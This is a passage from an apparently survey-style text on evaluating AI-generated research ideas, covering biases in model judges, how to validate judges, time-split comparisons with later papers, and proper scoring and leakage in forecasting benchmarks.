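The models' reasons looked much better than their scores. GPT-5's justifications covered between 86% and 90% of the reviewers' arguments. But another model, GPT-4.1, decided which arguments matched, and GPT-5 gave about twice as many arguments as the reviewers, which makes it easier to cover theirs. The scores may understate the models' ability, because the reviewers had read full papers and were partly rating the novelty of the experimental results. A human who saw only the short descriptions might not have matched the reviewers' scores either.

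In *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can tell if a planned experiment could test its hypothesis. They took 1,099 proposals from ICLR submissions, removed the results, and used the reviewers' scores to label 641 as sound and 458 as unsound. Twelve models each judged the proposals twice, once with standard instructions and once with strict instructions to reject any proposal that was not clearly strong.

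| Instructions | Unsound proposals approved | Sound proposals approved |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 74.0% | 91.8% |
| Strict | 19.9% | 36.2% |

The strict instructions made the models reject more proposals, both sound and unsound. If the two kinds count equally, the models were right 59% of the time with the standard instructions and 58% with the strict ones. GPT-5.4 was the best judge with the standard instructions but rejected every sound proposal with the strict ones. Claude Opus 4.6 improved from 63% to 69%, so the effect of a prompt has to be tested for each model.

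The reviewers had seen the results, so Ho and colleagues also asked 12 researchers to judge 327 of the proposals from the plan alone. The models still approved 64.8% of the proposals these researchers judged unsound. Only one researcher judged each proposal, so the human error rate is unknown. Models do detect gross errors. When Ho and colleagues gave 100 sound proposals experiments that badly mismatched their hypotheses, GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77% to 1%.

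Sinhahajari and colleagues studied research questions, which are simpler to judge than full proposals. They used a model to reconstruct the questions behind 746 well-cited computer-science papers. Six models then read the papers' main sources and wrote five questions for each case. When the judges scored each question separately, both of them rated GPT-5.5's best question as less obvious than the published one in 27.2% of cases. When they saw the questions side by side, this rose to 49.1%. Two experts then compared 50 pairs without knowing which question came from a model:

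| Rater | GPT-5.5's question less obvious | Published question less obvious | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 14% | 78% | 8% |
| Expert 2 | 38% | 56% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82% | 8% | 10% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 52% | 18% | 30% |

The experts agreed with each other in 60% of cases, but with the judges in only 22% to 40%. The comparison favours GPT-5.5, because the judges credited it with the best of five questions. If their scores were pure noise and never tied, GPT-5.5 would still win 83% of the time. The results show that the judges failed to recognise the questions that the experts preferred, but because of this advantage they don't prove that the judges' taste is the opposite of the experts'.

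### Position, self-preference and style

*Position bias* means favouring an answer because of where it appears. It can be extreme in small models. Before training, one model that Mule and colleagues used scored 3.6% on a test where random guessing gives 25%, which suggests that it nearly always chose by position. The remedy is to show every pair in both orders and count a win only if the verdict stays the same. Wang and colleagues did this for 1,200 pairs of proposals and found no stable winner in 250 of them. They reported those pairs separately, since a verdict that changes with the order doesn't establish a difference between the proposals. Norman and colleagues, who collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 judges, warn that reporting only a kappa, without swapping the order and repeating the comparisons, can create false confidence.

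*Self-preference* is a judge's tendency to favour its own output or that of closely related models. The usual remedy is to use a judge from a different family than the models it compares. Wang and colleagues used Gemini to compare proposals from GPT, Claude, GLM and DeepSeek models, then repeated the comparisons with a judge from a sixth family. The two judges agreed on 86.1% of the stable pairs and produced the same ranking. Self-preference doesn't explain the results for research questions either, since Gemini and DeepSeek both rated GPT-5.5's questions above their own. A judge from a different family may not be enough for comparing models with people, because judges may favour model-written text in general. In the study of physics project plans, model judges rated the models' plans about a point higher than the human ones. Evaluators comparing people with models therefore need human ratings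 for at least some of the outputs.

*Style bias* is a preference for text that is longer, more detailed or more polished. One remedy is to put all the ideas into the same format, as *LigBench* does by reducing each one to a target, a breakthrough, a method and an experimental design. Evaluators can also test the judge with edited texts. Wang and colleagues took 20 proposals and made two versions of each, one with a subtle flaw and one with harmless changes in a similar style. The judge rated every original as tied with its harmless version, but tended to prefer the original to the flawed version. This is good evidence that the judge responded to content, at least for the three parts of a proposal they tested.

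Adding a missing criterion to the rubric may sometimes improve a language model's judgments more than switching to a different judge would. The experts in the study of research questions complained that many of the models' questions were narrow, which the original criteria didn't cover. Sinhahajari and colleagues asked Gemini to rate how closely each question stuck to a single source, with lower scores meaning broader questions. It gave the published questions 0.47 out of 3 and the models' questions between 1.00 and 1.55.

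### Why agreement with experts is not enough

*The Alien Space of Science* (2026) used a model to judge reports of automated research projects and had experts check its judgments. The model agreed with an individual expert 68% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other 58% of the time. These figures measure agreement, so they don't establish that the model is a better judge than a typical expert.

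But a judge could produce almost exactly the published agreement rates without understanding the reports. Suppose that it always picks the longer report, and that each expert, for whatever reason, independently picks the longer one 70% of the time. Two experts then agree 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time, and the judge agrees with each expert 70% of the time. A judge that always recognised the better report would produce the same numbers if experts independently recognised it 70% of the time. There is no sign that length played this role in the study, but ruling it out would require testing the judge on pairs in which the longer report is the worse one.

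The problem also affects agreement among judges. The fine-tuned judges of Gong and colleagues agreed with one another far more than the human raters did, and the researchers take this as a sign that the training data contain a real signal. But the judges had all learned from the same labels, so they would also agree if they had all picked up the same irrelevant cue. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three model judges scoring legal analyses for comprehensiveness had an agreement coefficient of 0.41, against 0.09 for three human annotators. Yet each judge's scores correlated at only 0.16 to 0.33 with the average human score. These correlations are low partly because the human annotators were so inconsistent. By a rough calculation, even a perfect judge's scores would correlate at only about 0.5 with the average of three such annotators.

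### Checking a judge before using it

Before using a judge, an evaluator should decide what its score should predict, such as experts' preferences or the result of an experiment. At least two experts should then rate a sample of the kind of output the judge will score, without seeing the judge's scores. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which tests how models plan experiments, does much of this. On individual answers, the two experts' ratings correlated at 0.651 with each other and at 0.590 and 0.723 with the judge's. The paper separately checks whether the judge ranks whole models as the experts do, because a judge can get the ranking right while making many errors on single answers. It also notes that this check does not cover answers produced with a different prompt.

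The check should cover each criterion separately. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) cites a study of empathic communication in which agreement between experts and a model ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 across 21 criteria. The check should also include trivial judges, such as one that gives every idea a 3 or always picks the longer text, and report wrong approvals and wrong rejections separately. The evaluator can test for the known biases by swapping the order of the texts and making harmless edits. If the provider updates the model, the evaluator has to repeat all of this.

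A judge that is only moderately accurate can still save work if it supplements experts instead of replacing them, as *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* recommends. In a simple version, the judge scores every idea and experts score a random sample:

corrected average = judge's average over all ideas + average of (expert score − judge score) in the sample

Suppose a judge gives 500 ideas an average score of 6.8, and experts score a random 50 of them an average of 1.3 points lower than the judge did. Subtracting that difference gives a corrected average of 5.5. Because the 50 ideas were chosen at random, the correction works on average even if the judge is badly biased. If the judge's scores have a correlation of 0.6 with the experts', a refined version of this method makes the 50 expert scores about as informative as 74, but if the correlation is zero, the judge's scores add no information.

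### Is LigBench aligned with human raters?

*LigBench* describes itself as "human-aligned". It compares a new idea with similar papers from a collection of more than 11,000 conference submissions whose review scores are known. After each comparison it updates the idea's score with a formula adapted from the Elo system for rating chess players:

new score = s + K(S − E), where E = 1 / (1 + 10^((t − s)/d))

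Here s is the idea's current score and t is the paper's. S is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw and 0 for a loss, E is the expected result, and K and d control the size of the steps. Beating a highly rated paper therefore raises the score more than beating a low-rated one.

The evidence that the judge agrees with people comes from a test in which several PhD-level researchers compared 100 pairs of ideas. The judge agreed with them on 71% of the pairs for overall rating, 79% for contribution and 73% for soundness. All three are clearly better than chance, although the 95% interval for overall rating runs from 61% to 79%. There is no reported figure for how often the researchers agreed with one another, so we can't tell whether 71% is close to the best possible. The test also leaves out novelty, the fourth quality that *LigBench* scores. The novelty score depends mostly on how little an idea resembles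 the papers a search finds.

Agreement on single comparisons does not validate the final scores either. The main check on the final scores used 50 papers submitted to the NeurIPS conference in 2025. Accepted papers averaged 2.55 out of 5 for overall rating and rejected ones 2.04, which is encouraging. But on the same scale, GPT-5.2's ideas averaged 3.97 and GPT-5's 3.69. Both averages are more than a point above that of accepted papers, over twice the gap between accepted and rejected papers. The models' ideas may be that good, but a judge biased towards model-written text would produce the same pattern. Experts could test this by rating GPT-5.2's ideas and those of accepted papers without knowing which are which. Until someone does, the human test supports using *LigBench* to compare two ideas on three of its four qualities, but not to decide whether models have better ideas than people.

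## Comparing ideas with the research that followed

Anyone who rates a proposal before the research exists has to guess how it will turn out. In a *time split*, the evaluator instead gives the model only material from before a certain date and compares its ideas with papers that appeared later.

### How a time split works

The design has five steps and an optional sixth:

1. Choose a cutoff date and collect papers published before it.
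2. Give the model some of those papers and ask for ideas or directions.
3. Collect the papers published between the cutoff and some later date.
4. For each idea, search for the most similar later papers. Most evaluators use *embeddings*, which are lists of numbers that a program computes from texts so that texts on similar subjects get similar lists.
5. Decide whether any of these papers matches the idea, using a similarity threshold, a model judge or human readers.
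6. If impact matters, give more credit for matching an influential paper.

Suppose the cutoff is the end of 2024 and a model proposes two ideas for making language models state fewer falsehoods. The broad idea is to have a language model look up sources and check its draft against them. The precise idea is to train a detector that uses a language model's internal activity to flag invented dates in answers about history, then look up only those dates.

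One relevant 2025 paper describes a medical chatbot that searches journal abstracts and rewrites unsupported sentences. Another describes a detector that uses a model's internal activity to flag invented court cases, so that the model can decline to answer. Li and colleagues have a judge give 0 to 3 points each for agreement on the problem, the method and the specific new idea. They count a match when the problem and method together score at least 5 and the specific idea scores at least 2.

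| Idea and closest paper | Problem | Method | Specific idea | Match? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad idea, medical chatbot | 2 | 3 | 2 | Yes |
| Precise idea, court-case detector | 2 | 2 | 1 | No |

The broad idea gets credit for predicting a paper that few specialists in 2024 would have doubted somebody would publish. The precise idea gets no credit, even though its riskiest assumption, that a model's internal activity reveals when it is making something up, turned out to be right. Each detail added to an idea makes a match less likely. If a paper has to share four independent features with an idea, and each has a 60% chance of appearing, the chance of a match is 0.6⁴, or about 13%.

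### HindSight and later impact

Jiang (2026), in *HINDSIGHT*, applied this design to 200 ideas from one model, Llama-3.3-70B, on ten topics in AI. For half of the ideas, the model started from an existing paper and could search the literature from before June 2023. For the other half, it got only the name of the topic. Jiang compared the ideas with 27,589 papers published from June 2023 to December 2025. A paper counted as a match if it was among the 20 most similar to the idea and its similarity was at least 0.96, where 1 is the maximum. Each paper had an impact score:

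h = 0.6c + 0.4v

Here c is the paper's citation count, rescaled from 0 for the least-cited paper to 1 for the most-cited, and v is 1 if the paper appeared at one of seven leading conferences and 0 otherwise. Each idea received the highest h among its matches, or 0 if it had none. A second model, Qwen3-32B, also judged the ideas directly.

| | With literature search | Topic name only |
|---|---|---|
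| Ideas with at least one match | 81% | 42% |
| Average impact score | 0.297 | 0.119 |
| Judge's overall rating (1–10) | 7.44 | 7.40 |
| Judge's novelty rating (1–10) | 6.68 | 7.11 |

The model judge's ratings of overall quality did not differ significantly between two groups of ideas whose impact scores differed by a factor of 2.5. Among the literature-search ideas, its novelty ratings correlated negatively with impact (−0.29), and its overall ratings had almost no correlation with impact (−0.08). In the other group, the correlation for novelty was −0.14, which could be chance. Jiang concludes that model judges overvalue ideas that merely sound novel.

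The negative correlation could also arise even if the judge recognised novelty perfectly, because a truly novel idea is less likely to resemble anything published in the next 30 months.

The impact score is also a poor measure of impact. Citation counts are very uneven, so dividing them by the highest count leaves nearly every paper close to 0. The median literature-search idea scored 0.403, which is almost certainly 0.4 for a leading conference plus 0.003 for citations. The score therefore mainly reflects whether an idea resembled at least one paper from a leading conference. Literature-search ideas had more chances to do so, with an average of 9.0 matches against 3.3.

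The size of the gap depends on the threshold too. Nearly all similarities between AI papers on this scale fall between 0.91 and 0.98. At a threshold of 0.93, almost every idea had a match, and the literature-search ideas scored only 1.1 times as high as the others. At 0.965, they scored 3.8 times as high. They scored higher at every threshold Jiang tried, so the finding that they resembled later papers more closely seems solid. But an idea that starts from a real paper may also contain more of the field's vocabulary, which would raise its similarity to later papers without making it a better forecast.

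### Do broad forecasts earn more hits?

Li and colleagues have a judge model read each idea alongside the candidate papers instead of relying on a similarity threshold. Their benchmark, IdeaForecastBench, has 624 episodes, one for each combination of 52 machine-learning topics and 12 monthly cutoffs from July 2024 to June 2025. In each episode, a model proposes up to five ranked ideas. A search then picks ten candidate papers for each idea from roughly the four months after the cutoff, and the judge applies the rule from the example above. Each paper can earn credit for only one idea. GPT-4.1-mini is the main judge. A second judge, Qwen3.5-9B, scored the same ideas separately, but some of its judgements failed, so the researchers treat its results as provisional.

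The most successful strategy was to condense up to 60 recent papers into one paragraph and forecast from that paragraph alone. With this strategy and the main judge, four models scored as follows:

| Model | Episodes with a match | Share of the five ideas credited | Breadth (0–12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 95.4% | 55.3% | 6.48 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.9% | 52.8% | 6.58 |
| GPT-4.1 | 75.6% | 29.7% | 3.58 |
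| Qwen3.5-9B | 53.2% | 17.2% | not rated |

The last column suggests that the two Qwen2.5 models led GPT-4.1 because their forecasts were much broader. It would be surprising if two small models from 2024 understood the future of machine learning better than GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1-mini rated a sample of 832 forecasts for how specific they were about the problem, method, scope and test, without seeing any later papers. The Qwen2.5 forecasts also matched more papers each, with an average of 1.47 and 1.64 of the ten candidates passing, compared with 0.57 for GPT-4.1. Across the whole sample, 20.5% of the most specific forecasts matched a paper, compared with 40.6% of the broadest.

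Li and colleagues do not conclude that breadth explains the lead, because the broad and specific forecasts also came from different models, strategies and topics. When they applied a stricter rule that requires all 3 points for the specific idea, Qwen2.5-7B's lead over GPT-4.1 shrank only from 19 percentage points to 16. However, this score measures how fully a paper carries out an idea, and a paper can fully carry out a vague idea. A better test would compare broad and narrow versions of the same forecast with the same papers. Until someone does this, nobody knows how much of a high hit rate comes from foresight and how much from loose wording.

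### Directions and concrete approaches

Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, compared large sets of proposals with what whole research communities later published. They covered four areas: machine learning systems, code generation, world models (models that predict how an environment will change) and automated research. Six language models searched literature published up to the end of 2025 and wrote more than 90,000 proposals, which the researchers compared with 11,566 papers from January to August 2026. The models worked in four set-ups. One gave them only a definition of the area, and the others gave them an assigned topic, a map of common tasks and methods, or a topic plus other proposals from an earlier round.

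A judge compared each 2026 paper with the five most similar proposals on five parts of the idea: type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach and research plan. Rarer matches counted for more, with each part weighted by −log₂ p, where p is the share of 2026 papers that match another 2026 paper on that part. Among papers on machine learning systems, p was 28.3% for the problem and 4.0% for the approach, so the weights were 1.8 and 4.6.

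The baseline was how well the 2026 papers matched one another. On average, the proposals reached 18% of that level for ideas and 26% for the literature they cited. The baseline is demanding, partly because researchers writing in August could have read papers from January. Most comparisons also set only 300 proposals against 1,136 to 5,188 papers, so Zhong and colleagues let two of the models write as many proposals as there were papers, up to 17 times as many as before. Matching rose slowly and stayed well below the baseline.

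The table shows the share of 2026 papers in machine learning systems that had a match on each part, for two models with assigned topics.

| Compared with | Problem | Motivation | Approach | Research plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other 2026 papers | 28.3% | 42.6% | 4.0% | 7.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout's proposals | 10.0% | 20.3% | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash's proposals | 1.8% | 3.0% | 0.1% | 0.04% |

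Zhong and colleagues conclude that models find a community's directions but seldom its concrete approaches. Their results only partly support this. Approaches rarely match even between papers, so some of the drop from directions to approaches would occur for any author. Relative to the baseline, Llama 4 Scout did worse on approaches (22%) than on problems (35%) here, but in code generation it did better on approaches (39%) than on problems (25%).

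A separate test gives stronger support, though it covers only DeepSeek-V4-Flash in automated research. When the model could read earlier proposals, it covered tasks that made up about 94% of the community's task labels and methods that made up 91% of its method labels. It covered only about 50% of the combinations of a task and a method, even though its proposals each contained twice as many combinations as the papers did. That was up from 26% without guidance, but its score for matching ideas rose only from 1.67% to 1.83%.

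A proposal can address the same problem as a paper but miss its approach. For example, some language models consist of many parts, called experts, and use only a few at a time. Small devices lose time fetching experts from slow storage. In a 2026 paper, researchers retrained the component that chooses experts so that it would reuse recent ones. One proposal was to leave the model unchanged and predict from the prompt's topic which experts it would need. Both approaches are reasonable, so missing the community's approach isn't always a mistake.

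Models also tend to motivate their ideas in the same way, which may reduce how often those ideas match later research. In *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) gave nine models the earlier work behind 11,683 published papers and classified the resulting ideas. Depending on the model, 47% to 64% of the ideas were motivated by a need to connect separate lines of work, compared with 12% of the published ideas.

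### The popularity objection

The main objection to time splits is that they measure an idea's popularity rather than its quality. Researchers follow fashion, funding and the equipment they have. A mediocre idea that many groups pursued therefore scores higher than a good one that nobody pursued, which scores zero.

There is some evidence of this problem in *Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language Models*, which measures proposals with the *Future Alignment Score*. A search finds the ten later papers most similar to a proposal, a model judge rates the proposal's similarity to each, and the highest rating becomes its score. A version of the idea-generating system that Si and colleagues built scored 55.3 out of 100, while the same model scored 63.0 with an ordinary prompt. Yet reviewers in the 2024 study had found the original system's ideas more novel than researchers'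 own. The comparison is imperfect because the later version ran on a much smaller model and the system was never meant to forecast papers.

In the study by Zhong and colleagues, too, more matches did not indicate higher quality. Llama 4 Scout matched the most ideas of the six models, but blinded reviewers gave its proposals the lowest overall rating, 22.5 out of 100. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the highest rating, 46.9, close to the 49.5 of the published papers, but matched about a third as many ideas as Llama 4 Scout. Llama's proposals may have matched more because they were broader, although nobody measured their breadth. Each model's rating is based on only 16 proposals.

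One reply is to claim less for the measure. Zhong and colleagues say that they measure agreement with a community's choices, and that neither a high nor a low score by itself implies anything about quality. Jiang accepts a bias towards published work in order to measure real trends. The paper on the Future Alignment Score considers the score suitable for incremental research that recombines recent work, but not for ideas whose value would become visible only after a field had reorganised around them. For models trained on the score, it recommends adding a goal that favours novelty or diversity, and it warns that the score's one-year window would be too short for biology, mathematics or theoretical physics.

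A second reply is that experts like proposals that score well. *Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language Models* trained a model on proposals reconstructed from published papers, which raised its score from 63.0 to 69.7. Three graduate students compared 60 of its proposals, each with a proposal reconstructed from a real paper on the same question. By majority vote, the model's proposal won 25 times, lost 25 and tied 10. The students also preferred the trained model's proposals to the untrained model's. But they were unanimous on at most 12% of the comparisons with real papers, and training on thousands of proposals may have improved structure and detail as well as foresight. Their preference therefore does not show that matching later papers makes a proposal better.

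The third reply is a more direct test of the objection. If unmatched proposals are good ideas that the community overlooked, experts should rate them well. Zhong and colleagues had 11 reviewers rate 192 documents, half proposals and half 2026 papers, without knowing the source. Each document got two reviews, and all scores are out of 100.

| Documents | Overall rating | Feasibility | Expected success |
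|---|---|---|---|
| Papers with a matching proposal | 50.0 | 74.5 | 69.0 |
| Proposals with a matching paper | 39.2 | 66.2 | 54.2 |
| Papers without a match | 49.0 | 76.3 | 72.4 |
| Proposals without a match | 37.9 | 61.5 | 46.6 |

Unmatched proposals did worst in every column, which suggests that they were mostly weaker ideas rather than missed opportunities. Two things weaken this evidence. Reviewers read the abstracts, and a published abstract usually reports that the method worked, so papers had an advantage on expected success. Reviewers also correctly identified 86% of the proposals as AI-generated, which could have lowered the proposals' scores.

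Comparing the two groups of proposals avoids most of these problems, but the differences are small: 1.3 points for the overall rating, 4.7 for feasibility and 7.6 for expected success. Each group had 48 proposals. If expected-success scores had a standard deviation of 25 points, which is a guess, the 7.6-point difference would have a standard error of about 5 and could be due to chance. The reviewers may also share the preferences of the community that produced the papers. The review therefore makes it unlikely that most unmatched proposals were excellent, but a few could have been without the averages showing it.

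### How reliable the matches are

Hit rates can depend heavily on how a match is defined. When Li and colleagues required 3 points instead of 2 for the specific idea, the share of Qwen3.5-9B's episodes with a match fell from 53.2% to 5.0% with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, and from 49.8% to 19.1% with the other judge. The stricter rule also changed which judge found more matches.

People also find these decisions hard. In a study of an earlier version of the benchmark, several people labelled the same 30 pairs of a forecast and a paper, and their agreement was barely better than chance (a kappa of 0.135). Li and colleagues also checked the judge twice. In the first check, an expert labelled the pairs, reconsidered any disagreements after reading the judge's reasons, and finally accepted 36 of its 40 matches. In the second, eight annotators who never saw the judge's output accepted only about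 46% of its matches. They had brief instructions while the judge had worked examples, so they may have applied a different standard. The contrast still suggests that a judge's written reasons can persuade people, and that human checks should be blind.

The judge and people agree more often when the questions are narrower. Zhong and colleagues asked three people to compare 40 pairs of ideas one part at a time. The majority agreed with the judge on 87.5% of the pairs for both problem and approach, and on 70% for motivation, compared with about 50% for guessing. Scoring similarity on a scale may also be easier than giving a yes-or-no answer. In *PreScience*, Ajith, Singh and colleagues (2026) found that a judge using a scale from 1 to 10 agreed with experts' similarity rankings almost as well as the experts agreed with each other.

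### Training data and hints

A time split fails if the model has already seen the later papers. Controlling which papers it is given during the test does not remove what it learned in training, and search tools can leak more later work. Jiang set the cutoff at June 2023, but the model's training data run to December 2023. Jiang calls these six months a safety margin, but they come after the cutoff, so the model may have seen papers published in that period. One of the successful forecasts matched IP-Adapter, an image-generation method first posted in August 2023, within that period.

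Other studies found no sign that such exposure raised scores much. Zhong and colleagues found that two models whose training data ended before 2026 reached 26% of the human level for ideas, while four newer models reached 14%. Differences between the models could hide an effect, so the researchers also compared results within one model whose training data ended in March 2026. Relative to the human baseline, its ideas matched papers from before and after that date about equally well. Li and colleagues made a similar comparison for GPT-4.1 and found a difference of only 1.6 percentage points, with an interval from −5 to 9 points. They do not claim that their benchmark is free of leakage. The safest solution is to store forecasts before the papers exist, and Zhong and colleagues plan to score proposals written today against future publications.

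Some evaluations also give the model hints taken from the later paper. The Future Alignment Score study supplies a research question derived from such a paper. An untrained model scored 62.6 with that question alone, 51.3 with only the earlier papers, and 63.0 with both. Ajith and colleagues give models the most important references of the paper they have to predict, and *Sci-Reasoning* (2026) does much the same for papers from a leading conference. Such hints make a baseline essential. On the 10-point scale of Ajith and colleagues, GPT-5's predictions averaged 5.64, but simply submitting one of the supplied references scored 4.31.

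In *Priced Guidance*, Wen, Ma and Liang (2026) measure how much help a model needs to reach a paper's central idea and its mechanism. The model asks multiple-choice questions and assigns a probability to each possible answer. A second model, which knows the target paper, picks the right answer. This counts as −log₂ p bits of help, where p is the probability the first model gave that answer, so an answer with a probability of 0.3 counts as 1.74 bits. On 87 papers from May to September 2026, the best single model, Claude Fable 5.1, needed a median of 69.9 bits. A total of 70 bits means that the model's chance of producing the idea without help is at least 2⁻⁷⁰, about one in 10²¹, although the true chance may be much higher. The method makes hints comparable and gives no credit for vague ideas, but it still relies on a model judge. The target papers were also each day's top pick on a popular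 website, so the popularity objection still applies.

### Citations as a measure of value

Weighting matches by citations introduces another of the research community's preferences. *Beyond Single-Dimension Novelty* (2026) used a language model to classify 15,322 articles in the journal *Nature Communications* by whether their theory, methods or results were new. Articles with only new results received significantly more citations than articles that were new in all three, and were more likely to be among the most cited 1%. The classifications may contain errors, but this pattern is evidence against treating citations as a reward for originality. *Triadic Novelty* (2025) argues that citation measures favour new work that fits easily into existing fields.

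Citations also take time to accumulate. Jiang published the results in March 2026 and included papers from as late as December 2025, which had hardly had time to collect any. Ajith and colleagues treat old and new papers alike by counting each paper's citations in the 12 months after publication, but a paper that the field takes five years to appreciate will still score badly.

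## Scoring forecasts against events

Comparing ideas with later papers requires someone to judge what counts as a match. A forecaster can avoid most of that judgement by putting a probability on an event that will either happen or not, but a statement about a whole field has to be made much narrower before it can be scored this way.

### From one sentence to three questions

Scoring a forecast requires an event, a date, a source that settles whether the event happened, and a probability. A question *resolves* when someone uses the source to decide the outcome. One question from a set written in 2025 was whether the CDC, the US public health agency, would report at least 2,000 measles cases for that year by 31 December. People who disagree about how serious measles is would still resolve the question the same way.

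Suppose a model writes in December 2026, "Over the next two years, checking models' written reasoning will become central to AI safety research." An evaluator could turn this forecast into three questions and ask the same model for probabilities. The numbers here are invented.

| Event | Date | Source | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 100 papers at the 2028 ICLR conference have abstracts that contain both "chain of thought" and "monitor" | 31 May 2028 | The conference's public list of papers | 0.6 |
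| At least three of five named AI companies publish a test of whether people can monitor their newest model's reasoning | 31 December 2028 | The safety reports the companies release with their models | 0.7 |
| The UK AI Security Institute opens a funding programme devoted to this topic | 31 December 2028 | The institute's website | 0.2 |

Anyone can check these three events, but they wouldn't show that the topic had become "central", because all three could happen while most of the field worked on something else. The first misses papers that use other terms, and the conference could pass 100 such papers just by growing. Counting the share of papers instead would correct for growth but still miss papers that use other terms. Companies might publish the test because a law requires it, and a funder might support the topic through a broader programme.

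The questions also do not score the reasons behind the forecast. If the model predicted that this work would grow because written reasoning would turn out to be untrustworthy, it could get three good scores even if it was wrong about the cause. A single threshold also loses information, since 99 papers and 5 papers both resolve as "no". Asking about 50, 100 and 200 papers would recover some of it.

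### Honest probabilities and calibration

The Brier score is *strictly proper*, which means that forecasters get their best expected score only by stating what they really believe. Scoring by the distance between the probability and the outcome, without squaring it, isn't strictly proper. If an event has a true chance of 0.7, a forecaster who says 0.7 should expect a penalty of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42, but one who says 1 should expect only 0.3, so the rule rewards exaggeration. Counting how often forecasts fall on the right side of 0.5 isn't strictly proper either, because it gives forecasters no reason to distinguish 0.51 from 0.99.

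A proper scoring rule rewards honesty only on average, and a contest for first place can reward gambling. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of questions that all depend on one election. Suppose the election is a toss-up, and each event has a 0.9 chance if one candidate wins and a 0.1 chance if the other does. An honest forecaster says 0.5 every time and scores 0.25. A gambler who picks a winner and says 0.9 every time expects to score 0.09 if the guess is right and 0.73 if it is wrong. The gambler averages 0.41, which is much worse, but tops the leaderboard half the time.

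Forecasters are *calibrated* if events to which they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Calibration is different from accuracy. If 50 of 100 questions resolve as "yes", a forecaster who always says 50% is calibrated. Two other forecasters sort the same questions into the same two groups of 50, and 45 events happen in the first group and 5 in the second.

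| Forecaster | Calibrated? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Always says 0.5 | Yes | 0.25 |
| Says 0.9 for the first group, 0.1 for the second | Yes | 0.09 |
| Says 0.7 for the first group, 0.3 for the second | No, too cautious | 0.13 |

The cautious forecaster is badly calibrated but far more useful than the one who always says 0.5. A standard formula separates the two qualities:

Brier score = calibration error − refinement + b(1 − b)

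The term b is the fraction of all forecast events that happened. Calibration error is the average squared gap between each group's stated probability and how often its events happened. *Refinement* is the average squared gap between how often each group's events happened and b, so it is high when a forecaster can tell likely events from unlikely ones. For the cautious forecaster the sum is 0.04 − 0.16 + 0.25 = 0.13. A forecaster can fix poor calibration by adjusting the stated probabilities, but improving refinement requires better information or judgement.

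### Writing and resolving 1,499 questions

Writing good questions by hand is slow, and comparing forecasters takes hundreds of them. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) used language models with web search to do most of this work. They started with 2,500 texts, mostly news articles. One model read each text and proposed rough questions, and another added precise criteria. Other models checked whether each question was worth asking, whether it was unambiguous, and whether a model could resolve it. Only questions with top marks on all three checks were kept, and removing duplicates left 1,499 of the 14,073 candidates.

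The system wrote the questions around the start of October 2025, about events due by the end of December. In January 2026, three copies of a Gemini 3 Pro agent looked up each answer, and a Claude Opus 4.5 agent handled disagreements. An expert then resolved 100 randomly chosen questions, taking 13 minutes each on average, and found four mistakes. Two were wrong answers, and two were questions that the system should have annulled because the named source did not contain the answer. In all, three of the 100 questions deserved annulment, a lower rate than the roughly 8% on Metaculus, a forecasting website where people write the questions.

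The hardest outcomes to establish were obscure events that didn't happen. One question was whether the US Treasury would add at least five Venezuela-related names to its sanctions lists. The Gemini agents found no report of it and got the answer wrong, because answering the question required searching the sanctions database. Questions about a research field would often have this problem, since news sites rarely report, for example, that an experiment hasn't been replicated.

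Five combinations of models forecast the events. Gemini 3 Pro did best, with a Brier score of 0.134, followed by GPT-5 at 0.149, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did worst at 0.179. Only 29% of the events happened, so always forecasting 0.29 would have scored 0.207. The models' average forecasts ranged from 0.37 to 0.42, so they all overestimated how often the events would happen. Bosse and colleagues noticed that large institutions almost never carried out announced plans within three months. A forecaster could similarly overestimate how soon a field will adopt a new standard.

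This method could supply many questions about a field, but the existing set doesn't test that use. The system started from news, so most of its questions concern politics, regulation, markets and conflicts, and few concern science or technology.

### How tests on past events leak

Bosse and colleagues had to wait about three months for their results. A *backtest* avoids the wait by asking a model to forecast events that have already happened, using only information available beforehand. Some early claims that models could outperform *superforecasters*, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments, came from backtests. *AI forecasting in 2026* notes that many of the papers making these claims acknowledged problems with leakage, and says they are not conclusive evidence.

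Leakage can come from the choice of questions alone. Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100, and a researcher used the question for a backtest in 2025. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the answer could be known by 2025 only if it was "no", and a model that detected the backtest could deduce this. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one dataset and 10% in another gave away their answers in a similar way. Researchers can prevent this by keeping only questions for which every possible answer could have been known by the test date.

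Search engines can leak later information in less obvious ways. A web page may keep its original date after someone updates it. Even an unchanged page's rank can hint at later events, because today's search engine reflects what people now consider important. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" and allowed only results from before December 2018, the city's virology institute featured prominently, although it became famous only with the Covid-19 pandemic.

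A model's training data may also include material from after its stated cutoff. GPT-4o's stated cutoff was October 2023, and it normally responded that it had no information about later events. But when a prompt said its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date of a meeting between the US and Chinese presidents that month. This may have been a guess, since newspapers had discussed the visit in October, but Paleka and colleagues recommend leaving a gap of a few months after any stated cutoff.

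Other problems affect what a good score means. If people have already bet on a question online, a model can find and copy their forecasts, so a claim that it "matches human forecasters" may be circular. The questions on forecasting websites reflect what competitive forecasters find interesting. Questions written from old news can also be so specific that nobody would have asked them before the event, such as whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a street in Detroit.

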